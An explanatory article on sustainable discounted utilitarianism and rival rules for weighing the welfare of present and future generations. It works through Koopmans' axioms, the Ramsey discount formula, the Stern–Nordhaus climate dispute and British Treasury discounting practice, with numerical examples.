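# Sustainable discounted utilitarianism and related rules for protecting poorer future generations

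## How economists compare the welfare of different generations

Sustainable discounted utilitarianism is a rule for judging how a society shares well-being between its present and future generations. The economists Geir Asheim of the University of Oslo and Tapan Mitra of Cornell University set it out in *Sustainability and discounted utilitarianism in models of economic growth* (2008). They wanted to repair discounted utilitarianism, the rule that economists usually apply to long-term questions such as climate policy and national saving. Discounted utilitarianism gives each generation less weight than the one before it. Asheim and Mitra's rule also does this when the future will be better off than the present, but it gives the present generation's interests no weight when the present is better off than the future. Other economists have proposed different repairs for much the same purpose,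 and all of these rules use a few shared definitions.

### Streams, utility and social welfare functions

In this literature, a generation is everyone alive in one period, which may be a year or several decades, treated as though they were a single person. In *Discounting for climate change*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out that this simplification assumes that policy does not affect the size of each generation and that people alive at the same time are equally well off. She thinks ignoring inequality within a period is far from harmless.

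A well-being stream lists each generation's level of well-being, starting with the present generation. Well-being here means more than income. Asheim and Buchholz (2000), in *The Malleability of Undiscounted Utilitarianism as a Criterion of Intergenerational Justice*, use one number to represent everything that affects a generation's livelihood. Asheim (2016), in *Sustainable growth*, leaves out the pleasure parents take in their children's prospects, so that the children's prosperity isn't counted twice.

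Economists usually assume that the sequence of generations has no end. A planner who picked a final date would still have to decide what to leave behind in case the world went on, which would require a view of what came afterwards. The possible size of the future population also supports this assumption. In *Lecture 1 on distributive intergenerational justice* (2016), Asheim calculated that if the Earth stays habitable for another 500 million years with a stable population of about one billion, there are roughly a million potential future people for every person now alive.

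Utility is the number that an evaluator assigns to a generation's level of well-being. Each additional unit of well-being adds less utility than the one before, so a given improvement adds more utility for a poor generation than for a rich one. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who founded this field in 1928, thought of utility as enjoyment. Asheim treats the decline in added utility as a measure of society's aversion to inequality between generations, but the mathematics is the same under both interpretations.

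A social welfare function assigns each stream of utilities a single number, with higher numbers for better streams. The rules below differ only in how they calculate that number.

### Discounting utility and discounting income

The word "discounting" covers two operations, and much confusion comes from running them together.

Suppose a project will pay £100 to each member of a later generation with twice today's income. If utility is the logarithm of income, an extra pound adds half as much utility to a person with twice the income, so the £100 does as much good as £50 today. This adjustment discounts extra income because the recipients will be richer. If the evaluator also multiplies that generation's utility by 0.9 merely because it lives later, the £100 counts for only £45.

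If the later generation instead has half of today's income, the £100 does as much good as £200 today, and after multiplication by 0.9 it counts for £180. The income adjustment now favours the later generation, as it should, but the factor of 0.9 still works against that generation even though it is now the poorer one.

The 0.9 in this example is the utility discount factor, written δ: the number between 0 and 1 by which each generation's weight is multiplied to get the next one's. Economists often quote the matching utility discount rate, ρ, which equals 1/δ − 1. They combine the two kinds of discounting in a formula named after Ramsey:

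r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the rate at which to discount a later unit of consumption, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra unit loses value as people get richer (η = 1 for logarithmic utility). Two well-known studies of climate change show how much the second term, ηg, matters. According to Greaves, Nicholas Stern's 2007 review used 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4 percent a year, and William Nordhaus in 2008 used 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 percent. Only 0.9 points of the 3.6-point gap come from discounting utility, and the rest comes from different views about growth and η.

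Governments also use the formula. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, which British officials use to appraise public projects, set the discount rate at 3.5 percent and divided it into "time preference" and a "wealth effect". According to HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), pure time preference made up 0.5 percentage points of this, expected growth 2 points, and a separate allowance for risk the remaining point. The University of York (2026) reported that the government has since lowered the headline rate to 3 percent. The research centre CETEx had recommended setting pure time preference to zero, so the ethical dispute continues in practical policy.

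### Discounted utilitarianism

Discounted utilitarianism (DU) adds up all generations' utilities with weights that shrink at a constant rate. Write u₁ for the utility of the present generation, u₂ for the next, and so on. The welfare of the stream is

W = (1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …)

With δ = 0.9, the present generation has a weight of 0.1, the next 0.09, and the one after that 0.081. If a generation lasts thirty years, this δ equals a utility discount rate of about 0.35 percent a year, lower than the British figure for pure time preference.

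The factor (1 − δ) at the front sets the scale of welfare. It multiplies every stream's total by the same positive number, so it doesn't change which of two streams DU ranks higher. The sum 1 + δ + δ² + … equals 1/(1 − δ), so multiplying by (1 − δ) makes the weights add up to 1, and welfare becomes a weighted average of utilities. For example, when δ = 0.9, a stream with utility 10 in every generation has a raw discounted sum of 100, but its welfare W is 10. In *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2006) use "utility" for a generation and "welfare" for a stream, and their definitions require the welfare of a constant stream to equal the utility of any one generation in it.

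One can then ask whether a generation is better or worse off than the entire future that follows it. Let F stand for future welfare, the welfare of the stream from the next generation on, measured on this same scale. The formula for DU becomes

W = (1 − δ)u₁ + δF

and u₁ and F are in the same units. Take a present generation with utility 50, followed by generations with utility 10 for ever. Future welfare is 10, and the present is plainly the better off. The raw discounted sum for the future would be 100, which is more than 50, and anyone who compared raw figures would conclude that the future was better off when every later generation has a fifth of the present's utility. Nor does the normalised comparison depend on where the utility scale starts or how large its units are. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, changes u₁ and F in the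 same way, because the weights add up to 1.

### Two rules that do not discount

Undiscounted utilitarianism gives all generations equal weight. Ramsey called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". But if the generations never end, the sum of their utilities is often infinite, and two infinite totals cannot be compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) describes the usual solution, the overtaking criterion, which compares running totals instead. One stream of utility is at least as good as another if, from some date onwards, its running total is always at least as high. This avoids infinite sums but leaves some pairs of streams unranked.

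Maximin ranks streams only by the utility of the worst-off generation. If utility keeps falling without reaching a minimum, the rule uses the level it approaches. Maximin treats generations equally, since it makes no difference when the worst-off one lives, and it involves no infinite sums. It also ignores how well off the other generations are, so a stream that stays at 4 forever counts as equal to one that starts at 4 and then rises to 10. Economists associate maximin with the philosopher John Rawls and with Robert Solow, who applied it to saving and natural resources in 1974.

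### Where each rule goes wrong

An invented example shows the trouble with all three. In the stream called Growth, a poor first generation with utility 4 saves enough for every later generation to reach 10. The table compares Growth with three alternatives, using δ = 0.9 for the DU figures.

| Stream | Generation 1 | Generations 2 to 40 | Generation 41 onwards | DU welfare | Which rule ranks it above Growth? |
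|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 4 | 10 | 10 | 9.40 | – |
| No saving | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | Maximin only |
| Heavy saving | 1 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 9.19 | Undiscounted utilitarianism only |
| Depletion | 6 | 10 | 0 | 9.45 | DU only |

Maximin ranks No saving above Growth because the worst-off generation has 5 under No saving and 4 under Growth. It therefore rules out the first generation giving up one unit, even though this would double the utility of every later generation.

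Under undiscounted utilitarianism, Heavy saving is better. The first generation loses 3 of its 4 units, and each later generation, already far richer, gains a tenth of a unit. After thirty generations these gains equal the first generation's loss, and after that they exceed it. Heavy saving would still be better if each gain were only a hundredth of a unit, but the gains would take 300 generations to equal the loss.

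Under DU, Depletion is better. The first generation gains 2 units at a weight of 0.1, which adds 0.2 to welfare. Every generation after the fortieth falls from 10 to 0, but these infinitely many generations have a combined weight of only 0.9 to the fortieth power, or about 0.015, so their loss subtracts only about 0.15.

These numbers are illustrative, but economists have found the same faults in models of whole economies. DU's fault appears when production needs an exhaustible resource such as oil. Asheim and Buchholz note that any constant positive discount rate then drives consumption towards zero in the long run, even where steady consumption is possible.

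Undiscounted utilitarianism can require a society to save much of its output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an economy where capital of every kind earns 5 percent a year. The best share of output to invest is (0.05 − ρ)/(0.05η), which reduces to 1/η when ρ is zero. William Cline's 1992 study of climate change used ρ = 0 and η = 1.5, which imply saving 67 percent of output. Stern's values, which include a utility discount rate of 0.1 percent, imply 98 percent. Nordhaus's 1994 values, a rate of 3 percent and η = 1, imply 40 percent. The formula contains no term for the economy's initial capital, so a destitute society ought to save the same share as a rich one. In models that he considered plausible, James Mirrlees found optimal saving of up to half of net income. Zuber and Asheim (2011), in *Justifying social discounting*, connect this result with Rawls's complaint that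 utilitarianism may demand "heavy sacrifices of the poorer generations" for the benefit of much richer ones.

Asheim and Buchholz reply to this complaint with an example of two generations and a stock of 2 units, where each unit the first generation forgoes becomes 4 units for the second. If utility is the square root of consumption and there is no discounting, the best outcome gives the first generation 0.4 units and the second 6.4. Halving the second generation's weight changes the best outcome to 1 and 4. Switching to logarithmic utility, which flattens faster, gives the same result without discounting. A stronger aversion to inequality can thus have the same effect as discounting. Asheim and Buchholz prove more generally, for three classes of economy, that any efficient stream in which well-being never falls is the undiscounted optimum for some utility function.

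The reply is correct, but it requires the evaluator to know the economy before choosing the utility curve. Logarithmic utility (η = 1) gives a sensible answer with two generations, but in the encyclopedia's endless economy without discounting, the formula sets saving at 100 percent, which leaves nothing for anyone to consume. Asheim and Buchholz concede that if the utility function is left open, undiscounted utilitarianism excludes nothing that efficiency and equal treatment do not already exclude.

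The objection to maximin is that it may perpetuate poverty, as Asheim puts it in *Sustainable Intergenerational Preferences*. Rawls, one of its best-known defenders, did not apply it to saving between generations. The economist John Roemer, who otherwise favours helping the worst-off above all, also makes an exception because people want their children to live better than they do, a reason Asheim quotes in *Sustainable growth*. Roemer argues that a generation may waive its own claim to be as well off as its successors, but not its successors' claims.

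That asymmetry suggests that a better rule would have to let poor generations favour themselves and still stop rich ones from impoverishing their successors. Zuber and Asheim observe that discounting shields the poor from excessive sacrifice only so long as a generation's place in time matches its rank in well-being. The two match in the Growth stream, where the first generation is the poorest and the discount factor keeps DU from choosing Heavy saving at its expense. In Depletion they stop matching at generation 40, which has a utility of 10 and a future welfare of 0, and from there on the discount works against the poorest people in the stream. Asheim gives a similar intuition for the hybrid rules, that we should help later generations if they will be worse off than we are but do not owe them unlimited saving if they will be better off.

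## The case for discounting at a constant rate

Most economists still use DU, although they have known about its faults for decades. They use it partly because it is convenient, but it also has a rigorous defence, which began with Tjalling Koopmans's *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960). Earlier writers had mostly treated impatience as a fact about human psychology, but Koopmans derived it from a few simple postulates. Anyone who accepts these postulates and ranks endless streams must, for broad classes of streams, prefer to have good things earlier.

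### Koopmans' conditions

Asheim and colleagues, who criticize DU, restate the theorem with six conditions. In the table, x, y, z and v are whole streams, and a, b, c and d are levels of well-being for single generations. The stream (a, x) gives the first generation a and then continues with x. The sign ≿ means "at least as good as", and ≻ means "better than".

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
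|---|---|---|
| Order | The planner can rank any two streams, and the rankings never run in a circle | x ≿ y or y ≿ x; if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z |
| Continuity | Changes that are tiny for every generation cannot make a ranking jump | If x¹, x², … approach x and each is ≿ y, then x ≿ y (likewise in reverse) |
| Monotonicity | A stream with no generation worse off is at least as good | If xₜ ≥ yₜ for every t, then x ≿ y |
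| Sensitivity to the present | The first generation's well-being sometimes matters | (a, z) ≻ (b, z) for some a, b and z |
| Independent Future | If two streams have the same first generation, what follows decides the ranking | (a, x) ≿ (a, y) exactly when x ≿ y |
| Independent Present | Later generations have no bearing on a conflict between the first two | (a, b, z) ≿ (c, d, z) exactly when (a, b, v) ≿ (c, d, v) |

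Under Independent Future, if the first generation is equally well off in two streams, the planner can ignore it and rank the rest of each stream as though it began today. Maximin violates this condition. It ranks an endless run of 10s above an endless run of 5s, but adding a generation with 4 to the start of each makes them tie, because the worst-off generation then has 4 in both.

Suppose the present generation can have 5 and its children 8, or accept 4 so that the children have 10. Independent Present requires the planner to choose the same way whether everyone from the third generation on has 20 or 2. This is attractive because parents and children can settle such a question without forecasting life in the distant future. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, describe Koopmans' intuitive axioms, which are close equivalents of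 these two, as exceptionally appealing. Asheim and colleagues regard Independent Present as the weak point because it conflicts with equity towards later generations.

### How the conditions produce a discounted sum

The first step extends Independent Present to later pairs of generations. If two streams differ only in generations 2 and 3, Independent Future lets the planner delete generation 1. Generations 2 and 3 are then the first two, so Independent Present applies to them. Repeating this argument shows that the planner can settle a conflict between any two neighbouring generations without considering the others.

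These pairs overlap, and the overlap is what forces addition. Generation 2 can serve as a common measure: one can express a gain to generation 1, and a gain to generation 3, by the loss to generation 2 that would exactly offset it. Since neither exchange depends on the remaining generation, the amounts add up. Gérard Debreu and W. M. Gorman proved general results of this kind in the 1960s. With continuity, they imply that a sum represents the ranking, with a separate function for each generation:

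v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + v₃(x₃) + …

Independent Future also restricts how these functions can differ. When two streams share a first generation, the sum v₂(x₂) + v₃(x₃) + … ranks their continuations. If those continuations began today, v₁(x₂) + v₂(x₃) + … would rank them, and the axiom requires the two rankings to agree. Two sums of this form always agree only if one is a positive multiple of the other, apart from added constants. With δ as that multiple, v₂ is δ times v₁, v₃ is δ times v₂, and so on, so each generation's weight is the same fraction of the previous generation's weight.

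It remains to show that δ is below 1. Suppose δ were 1, so that all generations had equal weight, and compare a gain of one unit of utility for only the first generation with a tiny gain for every generation. As with Heavy saving, the tiny gains eventually add up to more than one unit, however small they are. Continuity then implies that giving no one a gain is at least as good as giving the first generation one unit. But a gain for the first generation must make things better, so δ cannot be 1. A δ above 1 fails for the same reason.

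Scaling the weights to add up to 1 then gives the DU formula, with v₁ as the utility function. Asheim and colleagues also prove the converse, that every rule of this form meets all six conditions. Anyone who rejects DU must therefore reject at least one condition. Maximin violates Independent Future, and undiscounted utilitarianism violates continuity.

Koopmans' proof had gaps. Bleichrodt and colleagues point out that he never stated which streams his axioms covered, and that applying them to every conceivable stream forces utility to have an upper and a lower limit, which he had not intended. They fixed this by restricting the theorem to streams that meet two further conditions. Each stream must be exactly as good as some constant stream, and a sufficiently remote future must not affect the ranking much. If well-being stays within fixed limits, as it does in all the examples here, the second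 condition follows from the others.

The theorem strongly supports the form of DU but does not favor any particular discount rate. A δ of 0.9 satisfies the six conditions, and so does a δ of 0.999999, which gives the hundredth generation almost the same weight as the first.

### Consistent plans and simple averages

A practical advantage of constant discounting is that planners need not revise a plan merely because time has passed. Suppose a project can deliver 8 units of utility to generation 2 or 10 units to generation 3. With δ = 0.9, generation 3's gain is worth 9 units to generation 2, so waiting is better. Generation 1 would rank the two options the same way.

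The plan can change if the weights instead fall sharply at first and slowly afterwards, such as 1 for the present generation, 0.6 for the next and 0.54 for the one after. Generation 1 compares 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 with 10 × 0.54 = 5.4 and plans to wait. When generation 2 becomes the present, it compares 8 with 10 × 0.6 = 6, so it abandons the plan and takes the 8 units, even though nobody has learned anything new. Economists call this pattern of weights quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Bleichrodt and colleagues trace it to Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak in 1968, and note that interest in such models grew because people's choices often violate Koopmans' axiom.

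However, the consistency argument supports the Independent Future condition more than it supports DU, because undiscounted utilitarianism and the sustainable rules that Asheim and colleagues propose also satisfy that condition.

The other practical advantage concerns risk. DU is a weighted sum, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. An analyst can therefore find each generation's expected utility separately and discount the results:

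expected W = (1 − δ)(E[u₁] + δE[u₂] + δ²E[u₃] + …)

DU's ranking does not depend on how generations' outcomes are correlated. Suppose one coin toss gives generations 2 and 3 either 10 each or nothing each, while another gives 10 to one of them and nothing to the other. Each generation's expected value is 5 in both cases, so DU ranks the two gambles equally. This makes DU much easier to apply, since joint probabilities over centuries are hard to estimate, but it also means that DU gives no weight to the certainty of inequality in the second gamble. *Choquet expected utility across time* (2019) supplies axioms for this combination of discounting and averaging, and identifies Koopmans' stationarity condition as the key one.

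### Sparing the poor, and favouring one's own

Many economists accept discounting for the less abstract reason that, without it, the people who save first would have to give up too much. The standard evidence is Mirrlees' result that present generations should save up to half of their net income if they do not discount. Discounting lowers that share. In the endless economy with a 5 percent return on capital and η = 2, the best saving rate is 50 percent when ρ is zero, 40 percent when ρ is 1 percent a year, and 20 percent when it is 3 percent.

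Rawls saw this effect but still declined to endorse discounting. He wrote that utilitarianism's excessive demands could be "to some degree corrected by discounting", but held that time preference "has no intrinsic ethical appeal". He preferred a principle under which each generation saves at the rate it would want earlier generations to have followed. Most economists, as Zuber and Asheim put it, took DU as "the lesser of two evils". This modest defence treats the discount factor as a device for getting acceptable saving rates, so an evaluator could reasonably drop it wherever it gives unacceptable ones.

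Kenneth Arrow argued in his 1999 essay "Discounting, Morality, and Gaming" that morality does not require people to be wholly impartial. They may give extra weight to themselves and those close to them, so a generation may favour itself over later ones and refuse to save at a ruinous rate.

Arrow's view seems more persuasive than the bare claim that later utility matters less, but it does not obviously support a constant rate. Favouring one's own generation explains a single drop in weight, between the present and everyone who comes later. It gives little reason to favour the tenth generation over the eleventh, since both are strangers. A single large drop at the start is also the pattern that leads later generations to abandon earlier plans. A defender can answer that concern fades gradually, from children to grandchildren and so on, which would produce something like DU. Whether it fades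 by the same proportion at every step is an empirical question, and there is no particular reason to expect that it does.

### The charge of unfairness

Ramsey thought that discounting later enjoyments arose "merely from the weakness of the imagination". Arthur Pigou, the founder of modern welfare economics, blamed a defective "telescopic faculty" that makes people see future pleasures as smaller. Both objected to giving people less weight because they are born later. The objection is still current, and CETEx based its advice to the British government on it.

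Defenders reply that equal treatment is harder to achieve than it sounds. Since Peter Diamond's work in 1965, researchers have looked for rules that treat an infinite number of generations equally and also count every gain to any one of them. Zuber and Asheim report that complete rankings with both properties exist, but that no social welfare function can represent them and nobody can explicitly describe such a ranking. A government therefore could not use one to choose a policy.

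This reply shows that one of the conditions must be given up, but not that it should be equal treatment. Ramsey's followers can keep equal treatment and accept a rule that leaves some pairs of streams unranked. The difficulty also arises only with infinitely many generations. For any finite number, a sum with equal weights is complete, continuous and sensitive to everyone's utility. Many people on Ramsey's side do accept a small discount for the chance that later generations will never exist, which is a judgement about probability and not about whose utility matters.

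### Stern, Nordhaus and current practice

The argument became public after Stern's review of climate change in 2006 and 2007. Stern used an overall discount rate of 1.4 percent a year, which supported immediate and deep cuts in emissions. Nordhaus used rates of around 5 percent and recommended controls that tightened gradually. A loss of £1 million a century from now is worth about £249,000 today at 1.4 percent, and £7,600 at 5 percent. Raising only Stern's utility discount rate, from 0.1 to 1 percent, would cut the £249,000 to about £103,000. Nordhaus's higher values for growth and η account for the rest of the fall. Both men worked within DU and disagreed only about its parameters.

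British practice followed Stern part of the way. In 2008 the Treasury added a second set of rates for very long projects, with pure time preference at zero, to match his review. The latest revision began with an independent report by two economists whom the Treasury had appointed, Mark Freeman and Ben Groom. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, cut expected growth from 2 to 1.5 percent a year, raised η from 1 to 1.25, and subtracted half a point for the possibility of rare economic disasters. With pure time preference still at 0.5 percent, the formula gives

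0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.875 percent.

They rounded this to 2 percent after comparing it with bond yields, survey answers and other countries' guidance, then added 1 percentage point for the risk of a typical project, giving the 3 percent rate now in force. The change to discounting entered HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) in an update of 28 October 2026.

None of that reduction came from valuing later people's utility more highly. At 0.5 percent a year, a person living a century from now has about 61 percent of the weight of a person living today. Freeman and Groom regard both zero and 0.5 percent as plausible, and acknowledge that there is little good evidence of what society prefers. They also recommend lowering the overall rate to 2.5 percent from year 31 and 2.25 percent from year 76 because of uncertainty about the economy, but the utility discount rate in the formula stays constant.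 Beyond 125 years, they would replace the standard rates with a full welfare analysis.

They advise taking the question of fairness out of the discount rate. They would drop the official test with zero time preference and have officials publish the undiscounted costs and benefits of long projects, so that people can debate fairness separately.

US officials lowered the government's main discount rate to 2 percent in 2023, but in 2025 President Trump restored guidance from 2003, with rates of 3 and 7 percent. The 3 percent rate is a thirty-year average return on government debt, and the 7 percent rate approximates the pre-tax return on private investment. Neither rate is based on an explicit judgement about how much later generations' utility should count. In the technical annexes to their review, Freeman and Groom find no consensus among governments on how to set the rate. They also concede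 that the Ramsey formula contains no concept of sustainability, so choosing its parameters carefully does not guarantee that later generations will be protected.

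## Sustainable discounted utilitarianism and what it recommends

Asheim and Mitra designed sustainable discounted utilitarianism (SDU), which appeared in its final form in 2010, to keep as much of Koopmans' framework as they could. They required the rule to give every stream a number, satisfy Independent Future, and stay at least somewhat sensitive to the present generation.

### The formula

Let u₁ again stand for the utility of the present generation and F for future welfare. Under SDU, the welfare of the stream is

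W = (1 − δ)u₁ + δF if u₁ ≤ F

W = F if u₁ > F

The first line has the same form as the DU formula, but F is now the welfare that SDU assigns to the stream starting with the next generation. Finding F requires comparing that generation with its own future in the same way, and so on for each later generation.

Suppose that δ is 0.9 and F is 10. Welfare is then 9 if the present generation's utility is 0, 9.5 if it is 5, and 10 if it is 10. Welfare stays at 10 if the present generation's utility is any higher, even 50, whereas DU with the same F would give 14 at that level.

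The two lines amount to a single instruction, which is to take the smaller of two numbers:

W = min{(1 − δ)u₁ + δF, F}

This is because subtracting F from the first number gives (1 − δ)(u₁ − F), which is negative when the present is worse off than the future, zero when they are equal, and positive when the present is better off. The DU expression is therefore smaller than F exactly when the present is worse off.

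This form of the rule shows that welfare doesn't jump when the present generation becomes better off than the future, because the two numbers are equal at that point. Both numbers also rise with F, so the smaller one does too, and an improvement in future welfare always counts, however rich or poor the present is. This is why SDU, unlike maximin, satisfies Independent Future.

### Calculating welfare backwards

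The formula defines today's welfare in terms of tomorrow's, so the calculation has to start with later generations and work backwards. This is simple if the stream eventually becomes constant. For example, suppose the utilities are 2, 5, 2 and then 4 for ever, with δ = 0.5. The stream is constant from the fourth generation on, so its welfare from that point is 4. The table shows the remaining steps back to the first generation.

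| Generation | Utility | SDU welfare of the later stream | SDU welfare from this generation on | DU welfare from this generation on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and later | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 3, because 5 exceeds 3 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 |

SDU welfare is 2.5 and DU welfare is 3. They differ only because generation 2's utility of 5 is higher than the welfare of the stream that follows it. DU gives generations 1, 2 and 3 weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and everyone afterwards a combined 0.125. SDU shifts generation 2's weight to later generations, so the weights become 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25.

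Generation 2 has no weight only because it is so well off. It could lose 2 of its 5 units without changing SDU welfare, but it would count again if it fell below 3. If it had only 2 units, welfare from generation 2 on would be 2.5, and the welfare of the whole stream would fall to 2.25.

Many streams never settle down, and Asheim and Mitra use a series of approximations for these. They choose a generation as a cut-off and calculate the DU welfare of the stream from that generation on. They then work back to the present, taking the smaller of the two numbers at each step, and repeat this with later and later cut-offs. In the example, a cut-off at generation 1 or 2 gives 3, and any later cut-off gives 2.5.

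Moving the cut-off later replaces the DU figure at the old cut-off with the smaller of that figure and the welfare of what follows. A lower value at one date can't raise the value at any earlier date, so the answer either falls or stays the same. It also can't go below the utility of consuming nothing, so it approaches a limit as the cut-off moves later, which is the SDU welfare of the stream.

### What the formula leaves open

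The recursive formula cannot define SDU on its own. Suppose every generation in a stream has utility 10, and someone claims that the stream's welfare is 3 from every date onwards. This claim satisfies the formula because today's utility of 10 exceeds tomorrow's welfare of 3, so the formula sets today's welfare equal to tomorrow's, which is also 3.

Asheim and Mitra rule out such answers by adding three requirements, all of which DU also meets. The welfare of a constant stream must equal the utility of any one generation in it. Welfare must never fall when some generations consume more and none consume less. The welfare of the remote future, once discounted back to today, must shrink towards zero.

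They prove that a function satisfying the formula and these requirements exists for every stream whose discounted sum of consumption is finite. The backward calculation produces one. If consumption stays below some ceiling, no other function qualifies, so the stream's welfare has a single correct value. For streams that rise without limit, the proof does not rule out other functions that meet the requirements, but none of them can give a higher figure than the backward calculation.

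### How SDU differs from DU

SDU welfare is never higher than DU welfare, because each step of the SDU calculation, working backward from the future, uses either the DU expression or something smaller.

The two are equal for any bounded stream in which utility never falls. Each generation's successors are then at least as well off as it is. Future welfare is a weighted average of the successors' utilities, so it can't be below that generation's utility, and the second line of the formula never applies.

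SDU welfare also never falls as time passes, because today's welfare is at most F, the welfare that the next generation will find when it does the same calculation. In the example, successive generations find SDU welfare of 2.5, 3, 3 and 4, while DU welfare is 3, 4, 3 and 4. Because SDU welfare never falls on any possible stream, including disastrous ones, a society can't monitor it to check whether it is living sustainably.

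Under SDU, the distant future limits the welfare of the whole stream, because today's SDU welfare can't exceed the DU welfare of the stream from any later date. In the earlier comparison, DU ranked Depletion, in which everyone after the first forty generations has 0, slightly above Growth. Under SDU, Depletion's welfare is 0, because each of the forty prosperous generations is better off than a future worth 0. Growth, Heavy saving and No saving never fall, so they keep their DU scores of 9.40, 9.19 and 5. SDU therefore ranks Growth above all three alternatives, which none of the earlier rules did.

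The score of 0 for Depletion is also rather severe. Depletion has forty good generations, yet SDU treats it as equal to a stream in which every generation has 0. In an economy where consumption must eventually dwindle to nothing, every path has the same SDU welfare, so the rule gives no guidance on how to share out the resources in the meantime.

SDU handles a temporary setback better than DU. Suppose that one generation has 4 and all the others have 10, again with δ = 0.9. If the poor generation is the first, welfare is 9.40 under both rules. If it is the fortieth, DU welfare rises to 9.99, but SDU welfare stays at 9.40 because the thirty-nine earlier generations are better off than their future and so have no weight. Under SDU, a single poor generation in an otherwise uniform stream counts the same whenever it lives.

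This equality no longer holds when several generations are poor to different degrees. With δ = 0.5, the stream 1, 2, 4, 4, … has SDU welfare of 2, and swapping its first two generations raises this to 2.25. SDU therefore does not treat generations fully equally, which Asheim and Mitra accepted in order to have a numerical rule that responds to people's interests. *The existence of anonymous, stationary, monotone social welfare functions satisfying restricted dominance* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2026) constructs a numerical rule that combines fully equal treatment with Independent Future, but its scores jump abruptly even between constant streams that are almost identical. SDU relies instead on a weaker principle of fairness, Hammond Equity for the Future. Under this principle, a stream never becomes worse when a better-off present makes a sacrifice that benefits all later generations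 uniformly, provided the present stays better off.

### A society that builds up capital

SDU can compare given streams, but what a society can leave to its successors depends on how its economy works. Asheim and Mitra therefore asked which path SDU would select in two standard models of growth.

The first is the Ramsey economy. Each generation inherits capital, uses it to produce output, and decides how much to consume and how much to pass on. Technology stays the same. Each extra unit of capital adds less to output than the one before, and this addition shrinks towards zero as capital accumulates. For any stock of capital, one level of consumption keeps the stock intact.

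An invented example shows how the result depends on the return on capital. Let net output per generation be the square root of the capital stock, and let δ be 0.8. Suppose a society holds its consumption constant and considers giving up a small amount now to leave more capital behind. For each unit given up, the present generation's loss of utility has a weight of 0.2. Every later generation can consume the return on the extra unit of capital, and these generations have a combined weight of 0.8. Since every generation starts with the same consumption, a unit is worth the same utility to each. Saving is therefore worthwhile if 0.8 times the return is more than 0.2.

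| Capital stock | Consumption that keeps it intact | Return on one more unit | Value of saving one unit (cost: 0.2) | Best path under DU | Best path under SDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Starts below 1 and rises towards 2 | Same as DU |
| 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | Stays at 2 | Same as DU |
| 16 | 4 | 0.125 | 0.1 | Starts above 4 and falls towards 2 | Stays at 4 |

The break-even return is the utility discount rate ρ, here 0.25. The society with 1 unit of capital can earn twice that return, so it saves and its consumption grows. As it accumulates capital, the return falls toward 0.25 and its growth slows toward zero.

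SDU selects the same path as DU here, as it does in any model where the path that maximises DU welfare never falls. SDU gives such a path the same score as DU does, and it gives every other path at most its DU welfare, which is below the maximum.

DU and SDU give different recommendations for the society with 16 units of capital. Its return of 0.125 is below the discount rate, so under DU it should consume its capital until only 4 units are left and consumption has fallen from above 4 to 2. Under SDU this would be a mistake. If the present generation consumed an extra unit, later generations would lose overall, and the present generation's gain would have no weight because it would be better off than they are. Saving more isn't worthwhile either, because the present generation would then be worse off than later ones, and its loss of 0.2 would count in full against their gain of only 0.1.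 Under SDU, the society should therefore hold consumption at 4 for ever.

Asheim and Mitra prove this for Ramsey economies in general. The technology and δ determine a threshold level of initial output. A society that starts below the threshold follows the growing DU path, and one that starts at or above it keeps consumption constant at the highest level it can sustain. The best path is unique in both cases.

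The result fits a view they find in Rawls and in the economists Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal. On this view, it makes more sense for a poor society to trade present consumption for future consumption, while a rich one should mainly care about equality between generations. SDU recommends different things to the two societies, even though both apply the same formula with the same δ.

### A society that depends on a finite resource

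In the Ramsey economy, discounting does limited damage. As the rich society runs down its capital, the return on the remaining capital rises, and consumption stops falling once that return reaches the discount rate. Consumption has no such lower limit in the second model, the Dasgupta–Heal–Solow economy, named after the economists who developed it in 1974. Production in this model uses labour, capital and a resource such as oil that exists in a fixed amount, and nothing can be produced without some capital and some of the resource.

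Because the stock of the resource is finite, its use has to fall towards zero. Consumption doesn't have to fall if people can add capital fast enough to make up for the shrinking supply. This isn't possible with every technology, so Asheim and Mitra restrict their analysis to economies in which some positive level of consumption can last forever. Even in these economies, each generation has to add capital just to keep its successors as well off as itself.

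DU fails in this economy because a large capital stock with hardly any oil to run it adds very little to output, so the return on capital eventually drops below any positive discount rate. The return could stay above that rate only if capital shrank along with the supply of the resource, but then output would shrink too. Either way, consumption under DU approaches zero. A δ very close to 1 only postpones the decline. With δ = 0.999, the discount rate is about 0.1 percent per generation, and the return on capital still ends up below it. People in the far future become destitute even though each generation has almost the same weight as the one before.

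Under SDU, a path like this has the lowest possible welfare, for the same reason that Depletion scored 0. Any path with steady positive consumption is better. Asheim and Mitra show that the best path under SDU is the one that would be best under DU if consumption were never allowed to fall from one generation to the next. Consumption may rise for a time, and then it stays level for ever. This restriction follows from the technology and the way SDU weighs generations, so they didn't need to impose it separately.

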